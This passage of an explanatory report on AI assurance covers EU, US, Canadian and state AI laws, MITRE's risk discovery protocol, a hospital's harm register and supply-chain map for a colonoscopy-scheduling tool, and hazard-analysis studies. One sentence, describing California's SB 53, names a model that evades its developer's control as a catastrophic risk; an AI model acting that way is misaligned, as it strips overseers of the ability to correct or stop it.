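On these assumed facts, the vendor has to manage the risks, test the tool, take it to a notified body and monitor it after sale. The hospital has the deployer's duties, but it does not have to carry out a fundamental-rights assessment, because Article 27 covers only systems listed in Annex III and this tool is high-risk through product law. Oddly, this means a public hospital that uses AI to time cancer checks does not have to write down who could be harmed, although a public authority that uses AI to judge benefit claims does. Data-protection law will probably require the hospital to carry out an impact assessment anyway, since the tool processes health records.

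The Commission could still reduce the vendor's duties. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where it will limit the AI Act's requirements on the grounds that product law already gives equal protection. Medical devices are among the products that could be affected.

### US federal agencies and "high-impact" AI

In April 2025, the White House's budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21, which makes US federal agencies responsible for testing the AI they use. The memorandum replaced the Biden administration's separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety with a single "high-impact" category. As Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* explains, a use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety.

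An agency must test such a use before deployment and assess its impact. It must then monitor the use for harm, train the staff involved and maintain human oversight. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* reports that agencies had 365 days to document these practices. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, but the agency must publish the waiver. The agency must safely discontinue any use that neither complies nor has a waiver.

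The colonoscopy tool would probably be high-impact in a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* lists the memorandum's healthcare examples, which include patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. The department might reply that the tool only suggests a date and a doctor makes the decision. The strength of that reply would depend on whether doctors reread the reports or simply accept the suggested date. A private American hospital has no duties under the memorandum.

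The deadline passed on 3 April 2026. For *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Those that had met the requirements included the departments of Labor, State and Veterans Affairs, along with NASA, the General Services Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency. Others still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. FedScoop listed the departments of Homeland Security and Justice among the agencies that were behind.

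Some agencies had reclassified AI uses, which can remove a use from the high-impact category and end the duty to test it. The changes may have corrected mistakes or avoided the rule, and an outsider would need the reasons for each case to tell which. Compliance with the rule, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, does not show how often an agency's systems were wrong.

### Canada's impact assessment

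Canada's federal government regulates its own use of automated decisions one system at a time. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, first issued in 2019, covers systems that make, or help officials make, administrative decisions about people and businesses. Before a department puts one into service, it completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the results.

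The questionnaire produces one score for the system's possible impact and another for the department's efforts to reduce it. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, the department may take 15% off the impact score. The result places the system in one of four levels. Effects are likely to be brief and reversible at the lowest level, and are irreversible and perpetual at the highest. The level determines how much review, human involvement and explanation the directive requires.

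This ties the amount of assurance to the particular decision more closely than the EU's single high-risk class does. The cap on the deduction is sensible because it prevents a department from getting a grave decision rated as trivial by promising enough safeguards. But the department answers the questions about its own system, so an official who underestimates the harm also reduces the scrutiny. Peer review, which the directive requires above the lowest level, is a partial remedy, and the reviewer may come from another part of government.

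### Laws that regulate the developer

Three American states have passed laws that regulate the companies that build AI models, rather than particular uses of AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI, to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require safety frameworks from large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, beginning in 2028.

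The table compares these laws with the ones that apply to particular uses or products.

| Law | What triggers it | Discovery duty | Testing duty | Monitoring duty | Independent assessor required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III uses (from 2 December 2027) | A listed use, such as hiring or credit | Provider identifies risks; some deployers assess effects on rights | Provider, before release | Provider and deployer | No, except for some biometric systems |
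| EU AI Act, regulated products (from 2 August 2028) | AI in a product that needs outside assessment | Provider identifies risks | Provider, before release | Provider and deployer | Usually, under the product law's procedure |
| EU Medical Device Regulation (in force) | Software with a medical purpose | Maker manages risks | Maker produces clinical evidence | Maker | Yes, for class IIa and above |
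| US memorandum M-25-21 (deadline passed 3 April 2026) | A federal agency's high-impact use | Agency assesses impact | Agency, before deployment | Agency | No outside body |
| Canada's directive (first issued 2019) | A federal department's automated decisions | Department completes the impact questionnaire | Department, before launch | Department | Peer review above the lowest level |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | A large developer of frontier models | None for a particular use | None for a particular use | Developer reports serious incidents | Only in Illinois, from 2028 |

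The two kinds of law can apply to the same product. The colonoscopy vendor is probably far too small for the state laws to cover, but the company that made the model inside its tool may be large enough. The hospital could learn from that company's published framework how it handles the most serious dangers of its models, but not whether the tool overlooks growths. An Illinois audit would not show this either, though it would be independent, while the EU's assessment of a hiring tool need not be.

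California's law also addresses different harms. It covers catastrophic risk, defined as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, through dangers such as help with biological weapons or a model that evades its developer's control. If the colonoscopy tool's wrong dates led to a hundred late cancer diagnoses over several years, those diagnoses would not meet that definition.

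## Describing the use and finding its harms

Even where the law doesn't require it, the hospital needs a written record of whom the colonoscopy tool could harm, because testers mostly look for failures that somebody has already thought of. MITRE, the non-profit that built the patient-finding robot, has published a script for identifying such harms. *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) sets out an interview between assurance specialists and the customer who brings them a project. The first three phases, UNDERSTAND, IDENTIFY and DISCOVER, produce a description of the use and a list of concerns. The fourth, PRIORITIZE, ranks the concerns by risk.

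The interviewers send questions beforehand, collect documents and fill in as much of the description as they can. Ward and colleagues recommend at least two sittings, and ideally three, so that the interviewers have time to work through each set of answers before asking the next questions.

### Writing the use description

UNDERSTAND has eight steps. The customer states the problem the system should solve, then picks its sector and application area from lists. They say whether the system is in early development, in late development or already deployed. They describe its workflow in three to six steps, name the type of algorithm, and identify where people and the system depend on each other. Last, they say what they expect to happen if everything goes right. The interviewers repeat most of the answers back, using the customer's own words where they can, so the customer can correct them.

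When interviewers ask what problem the system is meant to solve, they steer the customer towards the goal and away from the tasks the system will perform, because the two are easy to confuse. A hospital manager might say that the problem is getting through 1,000 colonoscopy reports a week, when the real problem is that some patients come back too late. A tool could read every report in seconds without getting those patients back any sooner.

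The hospital's completed description follows MITRE's template, with three fields added for the scale of the use, the people it affects and the cases it excludes.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Problem | Some patients have their next colonoscopy too late because doctors work out the dates by hand and do so inconsistently |
| Sector and application area | Health; language processing and decision aids |
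| Maturity | In use at other hospitals, but not yet tested at this one |
| Scale | 1,000 reports a week, from a main site that uses a template and a smaller clinic that dictates free text |
| Workflow | 1. A doctor writes or dictates the report. 2. A language model extracts the findings, such as the number and size of growths. 3. Fixed rules from a clinical guideline turn the findings into a recommended date. 4. A clinician accepts or changes the date. 5. The booking system sends the patient a letter |
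| Algorithm | A language model, which the vendor supplies as part of the tool, followed by fixed rules |
| Human touchpoints | The doctor who writes the report; the clinician who signs off each recommendation; the booking staff who answer patients' questions |
| Expected effects | Dates that follow the guideline, fewer late examinations, and less time spent working out dates. Clinicians will need training |
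| People affected | Patients, who never see the tool, and everyone else waiting for a colonoscopy |
| Excluded cases | Patients with an inherited condition that raises their risk of bowel cancer, whose dates a specialist sets |

The workflow shows that the tool has two parts that can fail in different ways. The language model can misread a report, and the rules can turn a correct reading into a wrong date. The maturity field needed more than a choice from MITRE's list, because the tool counts as deployed from the vendor's point of view but nobody has tried it on this hospital's reports.

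### Collecting concerns and comparing them with other projects

In IDENTIFY, the interviewers ask the customer which concerns matter most and why. They assign each answer to one of seven sources: direct observation, a lesson from an earlier incident, inference from experience, policy, an instruction from someone senior, tradition, or other people's research. Knowing the source helps the hospital decide what to do about each concern. A doctor who fears that the tool will misread dictated reports may have seen other software garble them, or may just have a hunch. The concern goes on the list either way, but in the first case the hospital can ask for the garbled reports and use them as test cases.

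The interviewers also ask about concerns the team has already dealt with, since these can return as a project advances. Then they ask what might still go wrong after release if the system works as intended but more people start to use it or conditions differ from what the team expected.

DISCOVER is meant to bring out concerns the customer has not thought of. The interviewers show the customer a chart of assurance needs in 11 categories: scientific integrity, effectiveness, security, governance, safety, accountability, privacy, interpretability, equity, support for human abilities, and the public good. The customer finds their own concerns on the chart. The interviewers then describe up to three similar past projects and what those teams prioritized. Next, they go through the categories one at a time, asking about every need the customer hasn't mentioned, and finish by asking whether anything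 is missing from the chart.

In the 2024 version of MITRE's protocol, the step that uses past projects was only partly usable because the repository of past cases was still "a future effort". Until the repository held more than 25 cases, interviewers were to look for similar cases by hand or by matching categories such as sector and algorithm.

A hospital without MITRE's files can use published cases instead. The closest match for the colonoscopy tool is a real summariser at Changi General Hospital, which was part of Singapore's pilot. The risk the hospital put first was that the tool would extract facts wrongly or recommend the wrong follow-up for an individual patient. The AI Verify Foundation warns that a standard score for summary quality may give every fact in a colonoscopy report equal weight, even though getting the number of polyps (growths) wrong could make the whole summary useless.

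### Starting from a list or from people's concerns

MITRE's interviewers start with the customer's worries and then use a list. The pilot's participants used both as starting points, and the AI Verify Foundation gives examples of each.

Three pairs of deployers and testers started with a comprehensive framework and rated how much each risk in it mattered for their application. They were ultra mAInds and Aiquris, with a platform for searching company documents; Standard Chartered and PwC, with a tool that drafts emails to wealth-management clients; and NCS and Parasoft, with a coding assistant. For two public chatbots, the deployers and testers started with what mattered to the deployer and the people affected, and left regulatory frameworks until later. These chatbots were Fourtitude's, tested by AIDX, and Changi Airport's, tested by Guardrails AI and PRISM Eval.

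According to the foundation, working down from a framework is more reassuring when the deployer has to show that it complies with regulation. Starting from concerns is often faster, but the team may later have to justify leaving out a risk. This advice comes from the participants' experience, and the foundation doesn't report whether either approach found more harms.

The 17 deployers had similar priorities, whichever way they started. Inaccuracy, including incomplete or inconsistent output, was a priority for 15 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use were priorities for nine each, and unfair bias and damage to reputation for five each.

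That tie illustrates a point from *AI assurance?*, a survey of assessment methods by the Ada Lovelace Institute (2023), a British research institute. Assessors have to answer the question "a risk to who?", because a company may take risk to mean lost money or a damaged reputation, while the public thinks of harm to people. For example, bias in a hiring tool harms applicants, whereas bad publicity harms the company that uses it. A hospital that listed both kinds of risk without saying who each would harm could end up protecting itself before its patients.

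Working from a short list makes it quicker to find harms. IMDA suggests listing the application's common uses, checking which of its five risks apply to each, and then judging whether those risks are serious enough to matter. In its example, a medical chatbot for staff summarises patients' histories and advises on how urgently they need care. The summary might omit a condition or invent one, and the advice might steer some groups of patients towards a lower level of care. CREX, a startup whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions, followed similar steps after struggling to know where to begin.

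The colonoscopy team could identify the danger of misread reports this way. It would be less likely to notice harms that occur even when the tool reads every report correctly, because IMDA's list covers an application's output and not how the hospital uses it.

Longer lists have the opposite problem, since almost any risk can seem relevant to almost any use. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system designed to select the relevant risks automatically. It takes a use and a risk from a list of 24 categories compiled at MIT, searches the web for evidence for and against a connection between them, and calculates how well the evidence supports one. The researchers tested it on 200 cases from a database of real incidents and on 120 pairs that ChatGPT invented, in which the risk was supposed not to apply.

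When the researchers asked whether a risk applied, LITMUS did about as well as GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model from OpenAI. When they asked whether a risk did *not* apply, GPT-OSS-120B still flagged 55 of the 120 irrelevant risks, while LITMUS flagged 11. But LITMUS missed 23 of the 200 real risks, and GPT-OSS-120B missed none. At this stage a miss is usually worse than a false alarm, because an irrelevant risk takes the hospital a few minutes to discuss, but the hospital may never test for a real risk that was left off the list.

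One risk LITMUS missed was inaccurate price predictions, which led the property company Zillow to close its home-buying division. Given an anonymous description of Zillow's system, LITMUS found research on very accurate house-price models and classed the risk as contradicted by the evidence. It also counts a lack of evidence as a vote against a risk. Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge that a harm nobody has yet written about may be the most important one to flag, and they leave the final judgement to people.

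Lists of harms can also fail to teach people to find harms on their own. *Farsight* (2024) tested a tool that helps developers imagine harms specific to the feature they are building. It compared two versions of the tool with a written guide based on general advice and a list of 20 types of harm. The 42 participants, who all had experience of writing prompts for language models, first listed harms from an email summariser without help. They then used one of the three aids on a different feature, and finally listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. On average, participants who had used the tool named 2.4 more harms than at the start with one version and 3.0 more with the other, while those who had used the guide named 0.1 fewer.

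Seven raters judged the extra harms to be about as likely and as severe as the earlier ones. But the raters barely agreed with each other, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. None of them had been chosen for expertise in the relevant fields or because the features might affect them. The study therefore gives the hospital a reason to begin with the particular use, but it doesn't show whether people who start that way find the harms that matter most.

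### The hospital's harm register

The hospital combines the two approaches. It invites two clinicians, a booking clerk, an engineer from the vendor and two patients to a workshop, where they go through the workflow step by step and say what worries them. Only then do they check the result against MITRE's 11 categories. Their first five entries are these:

| Harm | Cause | Person harmed | How the hospital would notice |
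|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The next examination comes years too late | The tool overlooks a growth in the report, and the clinician accepts the date | The patient, who may develop cancer in the meantime | Specialists reread a sample of reports; patients develop cancer before their recommended date |
| 2. The next examination comes too early | The report mentions one growth twice and the tool counts two | The patient, who has an invasive examination for nothing, and others who wait longer | The share of early dates rises above its level before the tool |
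| 3. The date ignores a laboratory result | The result for a removed growth arrives after sign-off, and nobody revises the date | A patient whose growth was more dangerous than it looked | Staff compare new laboratory results with dates already sent |
| 4. The patient does not come | Doctors used to explain the date in person, but now a letter gives it without a reason | A patient who feels well and ignores the letter | More patients miss their appointments |
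| 5. Someone delays examinations to shorten the waiting list | A manager has the rules changed to choose the latest date the guideline allows | Patients who would have benefited from an earlier date | The log shows a change to the rules; the average wait jumps |

The group leaves the risk of leaked medical records to the hospital's data-protection assessment. Only the first two entries involve the language model misreading a report. In the other three, a patient could be harmed even if the model worked perfectly.

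### How discovery misses harms

If the hospital had analyzed only the model, it would have missed entry 3, because the colonoscopy report that the model reads doesn't include the laboratory result. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) warns that results can differ drastically with the scope of the analysis. Its lead author applied two safety engineering methods to the development of AI image generators. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst goes through a process and asks how each step could fail. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the analyst looks for actions by people or software that could make the whole system unsafe. The lead author used both methods at three different scopes, taking 10 to 12 hours each time.

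*From Silos to Systems* (2024) argues that the analysis must cover the people, teams and institutions around the model as well as the model itself. For the hospital, that means following a report from the doctor who dictates it to the patient who opens the letter. Deciding how far to extend the analysis beyond that, to the people who supply the tool's data and those who later rely on its dates, is a separate task.

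A patient at the workshop suggested entry 4. The clinicians knew that the date would now arrive by letter, but they hadn't considered that anyone would ignore it. Systems often harm people who never use them. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that non-users bore the harm in most publicly reported incidents. News reports are a skewed sample, but the same is true of the colonoscopy tool, which only staff use. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) cites research by Mun and colleagues in which members of the public named harms that complemented the experts' lists.

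MITRE's protocol is weak on involving affected communities. Its chart lists their involvement as something a project may need, but its interview questions are for the customer. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes an alternative from Britain's National Health Service, where a panel of patients, doctors and nurses helps assess the impact of an AI system.

A team can also miss harms if it assumes that human review has already removed the risk. The pilot's organisers counted 12 of the 17 applications as having a human in the loop, and in the hospital's description a clinician signs off every date. IMDA warns that a high volume of outputs makes thorough review difficult, because reviewers tire or come to trust the machine too much.

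The hospital can calculate whether the clinician has time to check every report. If rereading a report and checking the date takes three minutes, 1,000 reports a week take 50 hours. If the hospital has set aside ten hours, the clinician has 36 seconds for each report, which is long enough to see whether a date looks odd but probably not to find a growth the tool has overlooked. The hospital should therefore record in the register that the sign-off can fail, and it has to either find the other 40 hours or stop relying on the sign-off to catch most errors.

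The workshop might have missed entry 5 without a direct question about misuse. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared the risks that developers, researchers and news reports describe. They collected about 461,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and nearly 53,000 of those still contained the template's default text. The developers who wrote their own text concentrated on technical problems such as bias and the model's limitations, while researchers paid more attention to effects on society. The largest share of 869 real incidents involved malicious use and misinformation, which developers and researchers both underreported.

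Few fraudsters would have a reason to manipulate colonoscopy dates, so the hospital shouldn't expect the same mix. It should ask who would gain from a wrong answer. When CREX asked this, it realised that someone might try to make its software report zero emissions. In the hospital, the pressure is more likely to come from the waiting list, and the person who changes the rules may believe the change is harmless.

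### Comparing methods and deciding when to stop

No list of harms is ever complete, so a team needs a way to decide when it has looked hard enough. The most useful evidence comes from a healthcare experiment that didn't involve AI. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes two workshops held on the same day about a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each group consisted of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and both worked from the same diagram of the service.

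One group spent two hours on a structured "what if" exercise and found 61 risks. The other spent six hours on a version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) adapted for healthcare and found 72. Fewer than half the risks on either list matched one on the other list, fully or partly. The FMEA group gave 12 risks the highest rating and marked them for further work. The "what if" group had missed seven of these and only partly identified the other five.

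The researchers used the overlap to estimate the total number of risks, with a technique biologists use to count animals. Counting partial matches as half, the FMEA group had found 37% of the risks on the other group's list. If the 72 risks it found were also 37% of all the risks in the service, the total would be about 195, or 190 after a correction for small samples. The two groups together had found roughly 110 different risks, which would leave about 80 undiscovered.

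This estimate assumes that the workshops were independent and that every risk was equally easy to find. But the same facilitators ran both sessions, and obvious risks tend to turn up on both lists. Both facts increase the overlap, so the true total may well be higher. The experiment also does not show that the methods caused the difference, because the participants differed too. Potts and colleagues cite earlier work by Shebl and colleagues in which two groups applied the same method to the same process and found few of the same risks.

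Both workshops also missed things that people in the service already knew. Earlier investigations had identified communication with other services, especially family doctors, as a key problem, but it was largely absent from both lists because the diagram covered only the steps the service controlled. The FMEA group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but "parked" the question because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinic took blood samples.

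Potts and colleagues don't specify how much analysis is enough, but they recommend using several methods and combining the results with evidence from past incidents. The hospital could set a rule in advance for when to stop. A second group, with different people and a different method, would work from the same description without seeing the first group's register. If it found a new harm that could seriously injure a patient, the hospital would bring in a third group, and continue until a group found no new harms of that kind. The hospital would also search its own incident records, since mistakes doctors made with follow-up dates before the tool was introduced may well continue afterward.

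Anything the groups rule out of scope should go on a separate list that the hospital reviews regularly. In the London service, that list would have included patients' understanding of their treatment.

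## Tracing effects on people and organisations upstream and downstream

The hospital's harm register covers the people who handle a colonoscopy report, from the doctor who writes it to the patient who receives the letter. It leaves out the people who marked the growths in thousands of old reports so that the vendor could build the tool, and the people who will carry out the examinations the tool recommends. Neither group was represented at the hospital's workshop.

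*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines one organisation as upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. The organisation that receives the inputs is downstream. The vendor is therefore upstream of the hospital but downstream of the company that supplies its language model. The links can also form a loop. If the vendor uses the hospital's corrected dates to improve the tool, the hospital is also upstream of the vendor.

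### Mapping the links

The hospital can start from the workflow in its use description and work backwards, asking who supplied each component and what that supplier relied on. The people easiest to forget are those whose records the vendor used, the annotators who labelled those records, and the owners of any text the model learned from. To check for gaps, the hospital can compare its map with the roles listed in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025): providers of infrastructure, data and models; intermediaries such as labelling firms; companies that deal directly with users; and the users themselves. If the map has nobody in one of these roles, the hospital should ask the vendor again.

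Working forwards, the hospital asks who receives each output, what they do with it and who receives the result. This identifies the clinicians who use the tool, the patients it makes recommendations about and the staff whose work changes. It also identifies other organisations and computer systems that take the dates as input, sometimes without anyone reading them.

For each link on the map, the hospital records what passes along it, who could see a fault and who could correct one. The map is most useful where the person who could see a fault is not the one who could correct it. A booking clerk may hear from five puzzled patients in a morning but cannot change the tool's rules, and the model company, which can change the model, never sees the patients' letters. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a report from an American government agency, recommends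 that developers tell deployers about intended uses and that deployers report back on actual effects. The map shows where there is no channel for this information.

Correcting a fault can involve several jobs. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish halting a harm, repairing it, compensating for it and preventing it. Suppose a new version of the model makes the tool overlook small growths. The vendor can prevent further errors by fixing the tool, but only the hospital can call back the patients who already have the wrong date. If the map assigned fault correction only to the vendor, nobody would be responsible for those patients.

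The hospital also needs a rule for where to stop tracing. A workable one is to follow each branch until it reaches a supplier that the vendor cannot or will not identify, and to record that supplier as unknown.

Public sources will fill in some unknowns. Cen and colleagues built an automated search of news articles, press releases and company blogs, starting from 36 large model providers, and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They checked 50 of these relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in full. They could no longer check the source for four of the other five. But public documents omit private deals, and coverage is best around the largest companies, so a small medical vendor may not appear at all.

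Their dataset does show why a customer should ask about its supplier's suppliers. One entry records that IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger model. A client that listed only IBM on its map would miss that its application sometimes depends on OpenAI.

### The case that assurance neglects upstream harms

A map like this includes harms that AI assurance has mostly overlooked, according to *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* (Thomas, Roberts and colleagues, 2024). The article, published in *AI & Society*, argues that assurance has concentrated on harms to individuals and harms that arise when people use a system, and has paid much less attention to harms that arise while companies develop the system and harms to groups or society as a whole.

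Their first example is cobalt mining. More than 70% of it takes place in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where an estimate they cite puts the number of child workers above 40,000. Further along the chain, companies outsource data labelling to low-income countries, notably Kenya, and use large amounts of energy to train models. Two novelists have sued OpenAI, alleging that it trained its models on their books without permission. An assessor could test a product thoroughly and declare it ethical without discovering any of these issues.

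Thomas and colleagues consider the objection that many of these harms are not specific to AI, since the same mines supply laptop makers. They agree, but argue that AI assurance should therefore borrow from the checks that other industries already apply to their supply chains, such as human rights impact assessments and Fair Trade-style certificates. This seems right for minerals, because the hospital's purchasing department presumably has rules for buying computers, and it makes little sense for the AI team to invent separate ones for the vendor's servers. Labelling work and scraped text are different, because the hospital's existing rules probably don't cover them.

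Thomas and colleagues judge most of the borrowed methods to be immature for AI or poorly applied to it. They warn that using one in isolation can mislead, since a company might score well for its treatment of workers while damaging the environment. Even a real improvement can move the harm elsewhere, as when switching to cleaner power for training models increases demand for batteries, and so for cobalt. They make a good case that the gap exists, but they don't measure how much harm deployers would prevent by looking upstream.

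### How much a deployer can know or change

A hospital may be able to do little about a cobalt mine, because deployers often know little about their suppliers and have little leverage over them. Thomas and colleagues cite Intel, which took more than four years to understand its supply chain of over 19,000 suppliers. Hopkins and colleagues add that model providers can impose opaque or non-negotiable terms that disclaim responsibility, and that customers find it expensive to leave once they have built a product around one model. The hospital is in a weaker position than these customers because it has no contract with the model company.

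The strength of this objection depends on whether the problem shows up in the tool's output. If annotators failed to label small growths, the tool may overlook them, and the hospital can discover this without the vendor's help by testing the tool on its own reports. But if the vendor underpaid the annotators, the tool's recommended dates will look the same, so the hospital can learn about the pay only from the vendor, the workers or somebody who has investigated.

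The objection therefore applies most strongly to the harms that Thomas and colleagues most want assessors to examine. They partly concede this, since they address many of their recommendations to governments and doubt that voluntary checks will change companies that benefit from exploitation.

The hospital has the most leverage before it signs a contract. It can ask two competing vendors who labelled their data and on what terms, and count a refusal to answer against the vendor. It should then record any answer as an unverified claim, such as "The vendor states that it paid annotators above the local minimum wage; not verified", rather than writing "Labour conditions assured".

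### Getting evidence from suppliers

British national security agencies have a similar problem, since they increasingly depend on AI that companies build. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) sets out a framework for these agencies. Powell and Oswald worked at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. They interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia, and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives.

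The framework centres on a "system card", a document that collects the evidence about a whole AI system. The card has six parts: a summary, the system's purpose and legal basis, its supply chain, its performance and security, ethical considerations, and plans for training, monitoring and review. Ideally the supplier and the customer complete it together, although the customer alone fills in the part on purpose and legal basis. Other people then judge the completed card.

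In the supply-chain part, the customer first names the organisation responsible for each stage of the system's life and a contact there. The supplier then gives the origin of the data, hardware, computing power and models, and explains how it combined them. The customer can add a risk assessment, which might include site visits, questionnaires about whether the supplier collected its data legally and ethically, and checks on who the supplier's other customers are. A hospital probably doesn't need to inspect a software company's offices, but a named contact takes little effort to record and will save time if the tool starts to produce odd dates.

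Suppliers tend to use questionnaires and documentation to promote their products. Powell and Oswald found this in developers' model cards, which typically don't separate claims from evidence. One government interviewee complained that people can "just write down an opinion". Omissions are also harder to notice in longer free-form documents than in a fixed template, where they leave a blank. The hospital could add a column for evidence to its questionnaire. If the vendor claims that trained annotators labelled the reports, the hospital can ask for the labelling instructions and how often two annotators disagreed about the same report.

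A contract can turn some of these requests into obligations. Powell and Oswald suggest clauses that allow audits and spot checks, including by an independent third party, with arrangements to protect the supplier's trade secrets. Other clauses would require the supplier to report and fix faults, disclose the results of accuracy and bias tests, and keep a snapshot of the system when harm occurs. Without the snapshot, an investigator might have only a later version to examine. Customers can adapt published clauses for some of this. The City of Amsterdam has standard clauses, one of which covers the supplier's ability to explain why a tool reached a particular decision about an individual, and the European Commission has model clauses for buying AI.

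The hospital also needs advance notice of changes. Hopkins and colleagues warn that an update to an underlying model can introduce new errors into a product without the deployer knowing about the update or being able to reverse it. The vendor can only pass on warnings it receives, so the hospital should ask what notice the model company gives the vendor. It might then negotiate 30 days' notice, the vendor's own test results for the new version, and permission to keep the old version until it has repeated its tests. The right to test must apply before the new version goes live, so that the version isn't first tested on patients. Monitoring may catch unannounced changes, but only after they have happened.

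Some suppliers will refuse to answer. Powell and Oswald say the customer should then fill in what it can and decide whether to accept the remaining risk. A warranty, which is a supplier's promise that something is true without evidence to show it, can sometimes make up for secrecy. It may help the hospital recover money if the promise turns out to be false, but it doesn't let the hospital check the claim beforehand. Powell and Oswald note that incomplete knowledge may not be good enough for national security.

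Powell and Oswald illustrate the framework with three hypothetical cases and mainly recommend that agencies and suppliers try it on real ones, so its origin is not enough reason to assume it works. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, a summary on the British government's website, lists two limitations: the method requires broad expertise and considerable staff time, and it relies on suppliers who may not want to share information. Several of Powell and Oswald's interviewees doubted that even the security agencies had the skills to assess the evidence. A hospital with one part-time AI lead would do better to adopt the supply-chain map, the separation of claims from evidence and a few contract clauses than to attempt all six parts badly.

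### How an error travels downstream

IMDA's case study *Team CREX* describes CREX, a startup that estimates hotels' carbon emissions. Its platform turns a hotel's invoices, purchase records and electricity bills into "trust signals", which are structured data that other AI systems can read and use to rank hotels. A traveller who asks a chatbot for a green hotel might never see the emissions figure that influenced the answer.

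Suppose a hotel used 42,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity in a month and the software reads the bill as 4,200. At 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, it calculates the hotel's emissions from electricity as 1.68 tonnes instead of 16.8. A recommendation system then ranks the hotel above a competitor that reported correctly. A company books 50 rooms there for a conference and copies the figure into its own sustainability report. The error has lost the competitor business and made a third company's report wrong.

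The hotel could have caught the mistake because it had the bill, but everyone after CREX receives only a number. Hopkins and colleagues point out that different inputs to an AI system can produce the same output, which makes it hard to trace a result back to its source. A figure of 1.68 tonnes could come from a very efficient hotel or a misplaced digit.

CREX ties the software to a verified database of emission factors, the multipliers that convert electricity or fuel into emissions, to keep the model from inventing numbers. It also has people check the results. In this example, the database would supply the correct 0.4, but a person would have to notice that 4,200 was wrong. When IMDA published the case study, CREX had not yet introduced formal tracking of hallucinations, and the study gives no error rate. The misread bill is invented, and there is no evidence that a wrong figure from CREX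 has misled anyone.

Downstream systems might catch such errors themselves. In TTG Asia's *AI visibility critical for hotels, CREX highlights*, CREX's chief executive, Sam Hon, says that AI models compare what a hotel declares with information elsewhere, and that discrepancies can lower its score. Hon sells a product that depends on this being true. If it is, the comparison could expose a wrong figure where an independent one exists. But it could also lower a hotel's score for correcting an error, for example if the hotel fixed the emissions figure on its own website while three booking sites still showed the old one.

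This suggests that anyone whose output feeds other systems should label each figure with a date, a version and a reference to its source document. They should also keep a list of recipients so that they can send a correction to everyone who received an incorrect figure.

### The hospital's map

The hospital's dates travel in much the same way. Its map, with some likely suppliers and recipients filled in, has ten links.

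| Link | What passes | Who could see a fault | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past patients to vendor | Old colonoscopy reports, used to build the tool | The hospitals that supplied them, if some kinds of patient are missing | The vendor, by adding reports |
| Annotators to vendor | Labels that mark each growth | Specialists who relabel a sample | The vendor |
| Guideline authors to vendor | Rules for how soon patients should return | Clinicians who know the current guideline | The vendor, for the coded rules; the authors, for the guideline |
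| Model company to vendor | The language model and its updates | The vendor, if it repeats its tests | The model company; the vendor, if it can keep the old version |
| Cloud company to vendor | Computing power | Everyone, when the tool stops | The cloud company; meanwhile clinicians work out dates by hand |
| Tool to clinician | A recommended date | The clinician, if there is time to reread the report | The clinician |
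| Booking system to patient | A letter with the date | A patient who remembers being told something different | A clinician, who changes the date |
| Booking system to endoscopy clinic | The number of examinations due each week | The clinic's manager, by comparing bookings with earlier years | Hospital managers, by adding sessions |
| Booking system to family doctor | A copy of the date | The family doctor, if the full report is attached | The hospital, by sending a new date; the practice, by replacing the old one |
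| Hospital to vendor | Accepted and changed dates, used to improve the tool | Specialists who recheck accepted dates | The hospital, by restricting what it sends |

The hospital doesn't directly control the first five links, so it needs to ask the vendor about them. The last link is easy to overlook. If busy clinicians accept wrong dates without rereading the reports, the vendor will receive those dates as examples of correct ones. The hospital could agree to send only dates that a specialist has checked.

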